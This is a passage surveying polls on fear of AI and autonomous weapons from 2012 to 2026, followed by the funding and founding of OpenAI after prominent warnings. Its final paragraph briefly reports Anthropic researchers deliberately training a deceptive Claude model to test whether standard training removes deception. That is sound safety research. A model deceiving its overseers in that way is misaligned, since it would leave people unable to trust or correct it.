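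Interviewers first defined a robot as a machine that can help humans with everyday tasks without constant guidance, and gave factory helpers, cleaners and disaster rescuers as examples. They then asked people for their general opinion of robots and how comfortable they would feel with particular uses. Gnambs and Appel put the answers on scales from 0 to 9, with higher numbers more favourable.

| Average rating (0–9) | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
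|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A robot caring for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Europeans therefore became warier of robots, though their general opinion was still favourable in 2017. The general rating fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30. These changes are modest, but Gnambs and Appel pointed out that deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes shift them by about 0.22 on average, which is close to the fall in the general rating.

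The warnings about loss of control are a poor explanation for this pattern. Almost half of the decline in the general rating had happened by December 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview. After that, by far the largest fall was in comfort with robots at work. People became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, even though a fault in either could be fatal. If Hawking and Musk had made Europeans afraid of intelligent machines, the fear would probably have extended beyond the workplace.

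Fear of losing jobs fits the figures better. Gnambs and Appel suspected that news stories about robots replacing workers had affected opinion, and found that manual workers and people with less education were more negative about robots. But people in countries with higher unemployment were, if anything, slightly more favourable to them, which Gnambs and Appel had not expected. They said their data could not show what caused the decline. Interviewers also spoke to different people each time, so nobody knows which individuals changed their minds.

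The decline also varied by country. Opinion in Sweden fell by 0.41 standard deviations, although Swedes remained among the most favourable in Europe, while opinion in Italy and Portugal hardly changed. Unfamiliarity with robots cannot explain the decline. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) noted that people with personal experience of robots liked them more and that such experience was becoming more common, which by itself should have raised the ratings.

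The definition of a robot limits what anyone can conclude from the series. People had just heard about a factory helper and a robot cleaner, so they were not thinking of superintelligence. Some may have worried about it a great deal without mentioning it to interviewers.

### The same question in 2015 and 2023

Monmouth University in New Jersey telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, soon after the warnings from Hawking, Musk, Gates and Wozniak. It asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) put the same question to 805 adults. In both polls, it also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, a question Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987.

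| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | – | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72% | 73% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | – | 12% | 35% |

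The proportion of Americans who expected AI to do mostly harm hardly changed in 36 years. It was already nearly four in ten in 1987, before Hawking and Musk had said anything on the subject. Between 1987 and 2015, the proportion who expected mostly good fell, while the proportion who expected good and harm in equal measure grew. The warnings of 2014 may have contributed to this shift, but so may other events in those 28 years.

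Worry that AI threatens human existence rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023. The margins of error were about three points in the first poll and six in the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The order of the questions might explain some of it. In 2023, interviewers had just asked about ChatGPT, students using it to cheat, and whether AI needed a federal regulator like the one for medicines. The 2015 poll included none of these questions, and someone who has just considered whether AI needs a regulator may more readily think of it as dangerous. Answers to the questions about general harm, jobs and quality of life, which came before the new ones in 2023, stayed the same.

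British polling suggests that the increase was at least partly real. YouGov has asked about the likely causes of human extinction since 2016, and the share choosing robots or AI jumped ten points in 2023. By then ChatGPT was in wide use, and senior AI researchers had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Americans' opinion of AI's everyday effects also worsened. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found that the share of adults who thought AI's positives outweighed its negatives fell from 48 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2023.

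Public fear shows less sign of change before ChatGPT. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025) compared surveys from 2018 and 2021 with 7.5 million Twitter posts and found that concern stayed constant. But they studied worries such as privacy and cybersecurity, which can stay level while fear of extinction rises.

None of these series can show whether the famous warnings frightened people, because nobody asked the Monmouth question in 2013. If 30 per cent of Americans would have said that year that they were worried, the warnings could have had a large effect before the first poll, but if the figure would already have been 44 per cent, they may have had none.

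### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An experiment could make up for the missing poll. Researchers would give the same warning to several randomly chosen groups, attributing it to Hawking for one group, to an unknown AI researcher for another, and to no one for the rest, and then compare how worried each group was. No one appears to have published such an experiment on AI warnings between 2014 and 2018.

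The closest evidence from the time comes from Monmouth's 2015 poll, which compared people by how much they had heard about recent developments in AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 44 per cent were worried about AI's threat to human existence, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. People who followed the news were about as worried as people who did not, which suggests that the warnings did not frighten everyone they reached.

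Education complicates this comparison. Only 28 per cent of college graduates were worried, compared with 54 per cent of people with no more than a high school education, and graduates were also more likely to have heard a lot about AI. News might have worried some graduates and still left graduates as a group less worried than average. The group who had heard a lot was also small, at about 120 people. Still, nearly half of the people who said they had heard nothing about recent AI were worried. Their worry must have come from something other than recent news, perhaps films or the question itself.

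Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk could persuade readers without a famous name attached. His *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes how he assigned about three thousand readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was a risk, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a control. He removed the authors' names, and only about 10 per cent of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

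Readers' concern rose by an average of about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of that increase remained a month later. The four essays did not differ significantly in their effect. One of them, *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, relied so heavily on eminent people that one reader complained of an argument from authority. It was no more persuasive than the others, although it was also only about a fifth as long.

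Alexander's own reputation may have influenced the results, since he hosted the essays on his blog. One commenter wondered whether someone "less beloved" would have got the same result. His readers were also unusual, in that only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate. The experiment shows that an argument can shift opinion a little without a celebrity to deliver it, but not how much a celebrity would add.

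A later study did include material about Hawking and Musk: a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN report on Hawking's and a CNBC article about Hawking. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study, a series of ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. In each survey, 50 Americans or Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

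The CNN report did particularly well, and one commenter attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whose book Musk had recommended, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had unremarkable results. The study can't settle their disagreement, because no two groups received the same words from different speakers. It also had no group that watched something unrelated, so it can't rule out that some people raised their estimates because they had just seen a frightening video and could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

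An event at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from AI, produced a larger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both times. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while a fifth of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who know little may therefore be the easiest to alarm, but an audience with a median starting estimate of 50 per cent is not typical, and the change could have been due to the speakers, their arguments or both.

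Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich varied the danger instead of the speaker, showing headlines about AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that people who read apocalyptic warnings were still aware of the harms AI already causes, contrary to critics' frequent complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. This removes one objection to what Hawking and Musk said, but it doesn't show that their warnings had any effect.

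*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), written by groups that hope to mobilise the public over AI, found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had raised public interest. The groups would presumably have welcomed such evidence, which makes the finding more credible. They were more impressed by films and documentaries such as *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change.

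### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Americans have recently become more negative about AI while using it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that a growing number thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had also found that Americans expected job losses, though workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and education in both years, so its polls are better evidence that opinion worsened than two unrelated polls would be.

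Gallup had found that people with experience of AI tended to view it more positively, and suggested that acceptance might grow as more people used it. Quinnipiac's results do not support that suggestion so far. Similarly, a decade earlier, Europeans who had used robots liked them better than those who had not, but overall opinion of robots still fell.

Whether young people are more worried about AI than older people depends on which fear a pollster asks about. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 46 per cent of Americans under 35 were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 61 per cent of those over 55. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

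The British public is watching AI with "more fear than excitement", according to a King's College London survey that Desmarais (2026) reported in May. Of the 2,000 people asked whether they agreed with statements about AI, 41 per cent were afraid of it, 48 per cent would rather avoid it and 24 per cent thought it positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement. The 41 per cent is not comparable with Monmouth's 44 per cent in 2015. Monmouth asked Americans about a threat to human existence, while someone in Britain could be afraid of AI because of fraud or redundancy.

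Some recent survey answers about extinction are hard to interpret. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reported on a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults that October, in which 61 per cent also thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". If the headline is right, at least one person in ten must have considered both outcomes likely. They may have answered each question without thinking about the other, or they may have believed that a machine could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, for example if someone gave it dangerous weapons.

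Experts and the public seem to disagree more about AI than they did on Twitter in 2017. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 possible developments, from medical diagnosis to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and thought the developments more likely to happen. This comparison is more reliable than one based on counting emotional words, but because the experts were academics, it provides little evidence about people who work at AI companies.

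People who say they are worried about AI are mostly worried about things other than extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published while Rishi Sunak was prime minister, found that half of Britons associated AI mainly with its impact on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and far fewer with a risk to humanity's survival. Those answers had barely changed in six months. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* reports that 57 per cent of the public surveyed in 2026 expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. It also reports that 22 per cent thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, as did about a third of university students.

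## What the public thinks of autonomous weapons

In May 2013, eleven months before Hawking published his article about AI, a majority of Americans already opposed autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was only a few weeks old. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had predicted its rise, arranged for the polling company YouGov to question 1,000 adults online, and described the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*

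Millar and Moon give her exact wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She first explained that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose their own targets. She then asked how people felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Of all respondents, 55 per cent were opposed, including 39 per cent strongly opposed, while 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were not sure. In answer to a second question, 53 per cent supported a campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life.

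Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, and among people who were well educated or followed the news. The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots,' support for new ban* (2013) reported that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel were opposed. That figure is rough because the survey's sample of 1,000 adults probably included few of them.

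Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Opponents most often wrote that machines cannot judge situations as well as humans can, and many called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Carpenter noted in Good Authority that very few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, although Ronald Arkin argued for the weapons on the grounds that they might spare civilians.

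### Whether the name frightened people

Critics accused the campaign of scaring people with the phrase "killer robots". To test this, Carpenter asked half of her respondents about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and the other half about "lethal robots" and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The two halves gave almost the same answers. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

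Her test shows that the label made little difference within a survey. But both halves of the sample had also read that these machines would choose whom to shoot without a human, which may have frightened them whatever the label. She also could not test how years of headlines about killer robots might affect people's views.

Films may have influenced opinion. One of Carpenter's undecided respondents wrote that the weapons sounded like "the terminator in real life". In a later survey experiment, Kevin Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more of the frightening films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. However, the researchers had not assigned the films, so people who already disliked such machines may have watched more of them.

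### The Martens Clause

Carpenter wanted these numbers because of the Martens Clause, on which campaigners base their legal argument about human dignity. Diplomats at The Hague added the clause in 1899 because they knew that their new rules could not cover every future weapon or situation. Named after the Russian delegate who proposed it, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience" in cases the rules don't cover. Later treaties repeat it in slightly different words.

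If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the law already counts against it. Human Rights Watch had made this argument in *Losing Humanity*, but its evidence of public revulsion was anecdotal. Carpenter set out to measure how common it was.

The clause does not specify how to measure the public conscience or how large a majority is needed. Lawyers disagree about what it obliges states to do. Carpenter acknowledged that its drafters probably meant world opinion, which a survey of Americans cannot represent. Conscience may also be more than opinion, which became the main issue when another political scientist repeated her survey.

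### Horowitz's experiment

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania thought that Carpenter had asked her question without enough context. People who know nothing about autonomous weapons might picture the Terminator, and people who dislike all weapons would object to these too. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) therefore asked some Americans a question much like hers and told others more about what the weapons would do.

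| Group | What the question added |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Protect, more effective | The weapons would protect American troops on ships and bases, and do it better than other options |
| Protect, not more effective | They would protect troops, but no better than other options |
| Attack, more effective | They would carry out attacks, and do it better than other options |
| Attack, not more effective | They would carry out attacks, but no better than other options |

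In the baseline group, 48 per cent opposed developing autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported it and 15 per cent were unsure. Support was significantly higher among people who had read that they would be useful. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to claim that the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had asked leading questions. She compared them to asking whether torture is acceptable when a bomb is about to explode and torture is certain to reveal where it is. Some people will say yes, but they have accepted a story in which torture works. She argued that a conscience restrains people from doing something useful that they believe is wrong. She also objected that Horowitz had tested only points in the weapons' favour. He had not told any group that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians,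 which were among the worries her own respondents had raised.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had measured how much opinion could change and had never claimed to measure conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, so he looked for arguments that might change their minds. If those arguments had failed, he would have had strong evidence that the opposition was firm. He also pointed out that Carpenter's own question framed the issue, and that most people have no settled view of autonomous weapons before a pollster asks them.

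Millar and Moon mostly sided with Carpenter. They imagined a survey that asks whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Anyone who wants to stop terrorists can say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. In the same way, people who approve of a weapon that protects troops may be expressing a view about troops rather than the weapon. Both researchers belonged to the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian group that ran its own poll, so they had a stake in the argument over method.

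Carpenter recorded people's first reaction and their reasons for it, but she could not tell whether that reaction would survive a government's case for the weapons. Horowitz showed that it would weaken, at least during a short survey, but he could not show where opinion would settle in a real debate, in which campaigners would respond. People who changed their answers may still have been following their conscience, because many would consider saving soldiers' lives a moral reason.

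### Telling people that the machine makes fewer mistakes

In a later experiment, described in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) told 999 Americans about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. They asked whether the commander should strike a suspected training camp with a drone controlled by a human pilot or with one that picked its own target. Before answering, some groups learned how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, a concern that is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

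When given no figures on risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The results imply that roughly 13 per cent chose it when both drones were equally likely to make a mistake, and roughly 60 per cent when it was slightly less likely to make one. A bigger advantage in accuracy made little further difference.

People had evidently assumed that the autonomous drone would be less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer a human pilot, so inaccuracy was not their only objection.

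Accountability affected public support less than campaigners might have expected. Most Americans in another survey agreed that it would be harder to hold someone legally responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but assuring people that officers would answer for unlawful killings did not make them more willing to use one. Rosendorf and his co-authors also found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity turned people against the weapons.

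The experiment forced people to choose between two ways of carrying out a strike, so someone could pick the more accurate drone to spare civilians and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons. The result is still awkward for campaigners, because it suggests that much of the opposition would disappear if the machines became more accurate than people.

Most such experiments had questioned only Americans, often about attacks on terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over Metal*, extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, and the kind of enemy had no significant effect. Mentioning terrorists therefore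 now looks like less of a problem than Millar and Moon feared when they worried that it would make people angry and so more willing to approve of a weapon.

### Polls for the campaign

In November 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative published *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a poll of people in 54 countries, and presented its views on public opinion to the CCW a few days later. Respondents were reluctant to endorse the weapons. Robohub announced that a global majority wanted a ban, but the initiative said it did not have a representative number of answers from every country. It had put the survey online and asked readers to share the link, which tends to attract people who already care about a subject.

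The polling company Ipsos carried out larger and more careful surveys. It named no outside client for the first, in January 2017. Human Rights Watch commissioned the second on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition had risen from 56 to 61 per cent. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that opposition was still 61 per cent in a third survey, also for the campaign, across 28 countries.

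Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", and distinguished them from drones. It gave no arguments for or against these weapons, but began the question by stating that the United Nations was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications", which may have suggested that something was wrong with the weapons.

Ipsos then asked opponents to choose their concerns from a list. In the 2018 survey, 66 per cent chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 45 per cent chose technical failures. It is easy to select a moral principle from a list, and the drone experiment suggests that many people who hold this one might set it aside to prevent civilian deaths.

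Human Rights Watch (2019) took the rise in opposition between the first two surveys as evidence that public sentiment was hardening. Adding Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands did not cause the rise, because opposition in those three countries also averaged about 61 per cent. But the change varied widely between countries. In less than two years, opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Opinions that change so quickly are probably not very firm. Human Rights Watch also said that the second survey had slightly revised the question, but Ipsos later said that the wording had been the same each time.

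In India, more people supported autonomous weapons than opposed them in all three surveys. In Israel, opinion was evenly split in 2018. The samples from India, China, Russia and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so the worldwide averages are less reliable than they appear.

### American opinion before and after the famous warnings

Hawking and Musk endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015. If they had turned many Americans against the weapons, opposition should have been higher afterwards than in Carpenter's earlier survey.

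| Date | Survey | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Carpenter | 55% | 26% |
| 2015 | Horowitz, baseline group | 48% | 38% |
| January 2017 | Ipsos | about 45% | 34% |
| Late 2018 | Ipsos | 52% | 24% |
| Late 2020 | Ipsos | 55% | – |

The last figure comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the 34 per cent from Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. The table does not show that opposition fell after 2013, because the questions differed. Carpenter asked about a trend towards using the weapons, Horowitz about whether the United States should develop them, and Ipsos about using them in war. Horowitz's sample was also not designed to represent the whole country.

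Still, there is no sign of a surge in opposition after the warnings. The only clear rise in a repeated survey came between 2017 and 2018, when campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, but nobody asked respondents whether they had seen it. Prominent figures may have made people care more about the issue, or hear of it for the first time, without changing how many were opposed, but none of these surveys measured concern or awareness.

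### Six military uses of AI

By 2026 armies were using AI for much more than choosing targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | Britain | Germany | United States | Taiwan |
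|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Controlling drones that jam enemy communications | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

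The last use, an autonomous weapon, was the least accepted in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues described it as a defence system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield with no civilians in sight. People would probably have liked an offensive weapon less. About a fifth of the American and British respondents did not rate the weapon.

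The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average agreement of 6.1 out of 7 in both Britain and the United States. Many of them must have endorsed this rule and also at least mildly supported a machine that breaks it. A campaigner could accurately quote the first answer, and a defence ministry the second.

### Whether one fear feeds the other

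Jungherr and colleagues expected people who fear AI in general to also fear giving it weapons. They measured general fear by asking whether AI would destroy jobs, take control of people's lives, help parties manipulate voters or threaten humanity's existence.

The study found that people who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military uses, not less, after allowing for their other attitudes. This was true even for the autonomous weapon alone. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a general willingness to use military force. A moral objection to autonomous weapons reduced support for the autonomous weapon but had almost no effect on support for the six uses combined.

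Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may also think it is powerful, and want their own army to have it before an enemy does. Vinge had expected governments to reason the same way. Alternatively, people who have thought a lot about AI may see both more danger and more promise in it.

The finding could also arise because some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make unrelated attitudes appear related. In addition, the analysis compared people with equally strong moral objections to autonomous weapons. If fear of AI makes people more likely to object, this comparison leaves out one of the main ways that fear could reduce support. The finding is therefore good evidence that fear of AI does not automatically lead to opposition to military AI, but weaker evidence that it makes people want armed machines.

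Education is also related to the two fears in opposite ways. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, American graduates were much less worried than other people that AI might threaten human existence. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, well-educated people were among the most opposed to autonomous weapons. Older people, however, have tended to be both more worried about AI and more opposed to the weapons.

The public seems to have separated fear of AI from fear of autonomous weapons more than newspapers did. A public more frightened of AI will therefore not necessarily support the campaign against autonomous weapons, because some frightened people may decide that their country cannot do without AI.

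## The money, institutions and rules that followed

According to the theory of social amplification, a frightened public pressures companies and governments into changing their plans. Some of the response to the warnings about AI happened that way, but the first large sums came from people who were worried themselves. Elon Musk paid for safety research and helped found an AI laboratory because of his own fears, which did not depend on public opinion.

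### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January 2015, days after researchers released their letter asking for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund such work. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he decided to give when he saw how many leading researchers agreed that the subject mattered. That can only be part of the explanation, and the letter may explain the timing of his gift better than his reasons for it. Musk had been warning about AI for months, and CSER (2015) noted that he was already one of its advisers and had just attended the institute's meeting in Puerto Rico.

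Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $1.186 million of this. The table shows a few of the awards.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge |
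| Heather Roff | $136,000 | Keeping AI weapons under "meaningful human control" |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A conference on AI and the future of work |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | A year of part-time research |

Weapons received about 2 per cent of the grant money, going by the figure in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. In its summer newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported the grants and the open letter on autonomous weapons one after the other, but the grants were mostly for making AI systems do what people want.

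Some of the projects dealt with problems that ordinary software already had. Tom Dietterich, who had taken the middle position between alarm and dismissal, studied how a program can detect a situation its designers did not foresee and turn to a person for help. Owain Evans worked on programs that learn what people want from their choices. Such programs usually assume that people choose well, so if someone puts off an important task, the program might infer that the person does not care about it. Evans wanted to allow for weaknesses such as procrastination. Other projects dealt directly with superintelligence. Seth Baum planned to map the steps by which people might build one and estimate the likelihood of each, as engineers do with the possible failures of a reactor.

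The field was still tiny. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than humans. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her award and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016 AI Impacts, supported by Musk's money, ran the first of its large surveys of machine learning researchers, which measured whether they shared his fears.

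The link between the warnings and these grants is well documented, since the main donor had given several of the warnings himself. It is less clear how much of the research would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first formal call for proposals in the field, but thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. It also noticed that deep learning, which would soon produce the most capable systems, was under-represented among the funded projects. This was partly because the institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew, perhaps deciding that so little money was not worth the effort.

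Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015, soon after Hawking's and Musk's warnings, but its stated reason was the prospect of machines matching human abilities this century, and it did not mention public concern. It went on to spend much more than Musk had given, granting about $5.5 million in 2016 to a new centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley and promising $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The influence of Hawking and Musk on this later spending is plausible at most.

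One of the 2015 grants also shows how safety research could make AI more powerful. Paul Christiano received money to study machines that act as a human overseer would want, without asking the overseer each time. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgements about which of two attempts at a task was better. Companies later used this method to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Christiano might have done the same work without the grant. He did it to make AI safe, but it also helped make AI a commercial success.

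### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI's founders discussed their reasons in private e-mails, many of which became public because of Musk's lawsuit against the company. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

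A month later, Altman wrote that the mission should be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested that five people govern the project, including Musk, Bill Gates and Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would own a superhuman machine as about whether anyone could control it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.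 Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and had begun to worry that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk create one too. The founders did not mention autonomous weapons in any of these exchanges.

The founders were vaguer in public. OpenAI (2015) announced on 11 December that its funders had committed $1 billion. It said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but did not name Google. The announcement called for AI to be as widely distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reprinted the text on the Future of Life Institute's website the same day, has the phrase "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" no longer appears on OpenAI's own page.

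Musk had advised Brockman to make the announcement appeal to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He had also insisted on the figure of $1 billion, so that they would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The founders wanted the public's goodwill, but nothing in the messages suggests that public fear gave them the idea for OpenAI.

The e-mails are good evidence because they predate the lawsuit, though the two sides later chose which ones to release. Testimony in court is weaker evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk told the jury in April that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of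 "sour grapes". According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

### Whether the fear sped up the race

Critics say that people who feared superintelligence helped to start a race to build it. The history supports much of this. According to DT Next, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", which Altman and Musk founded partly to compete with DeepMind. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety first. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk started his own competing company, xAI, in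 March 2023, the same month he signed the call for a six-month pause.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out told Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that its plan to publish its work might "increase the risk to the world", and sent him a Slate Star Codex essay that made the case. Sutskever, another founder, replied to Musk that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but that openness was useful for recruiting for the time being, and Musk answered "Yup".

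Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing discoveries that Google could copy at once. OpenAI's leaders had realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computers, and Musk had agreed that the non-profit structure might no longer be right. They fell out over his demand for control, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a profit-making arm the following year.

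The founders' defence starts from Altman's premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. If so, they argue, a careful leading laboratory can set an example, share the benefits and study the dangers. Anthropic's founders add that safety researchers need the most advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how Anthropic's researchers set out to train a deceptive version of their model Claude, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. They could hardly have tested this on a model too weak to deceive anyone.

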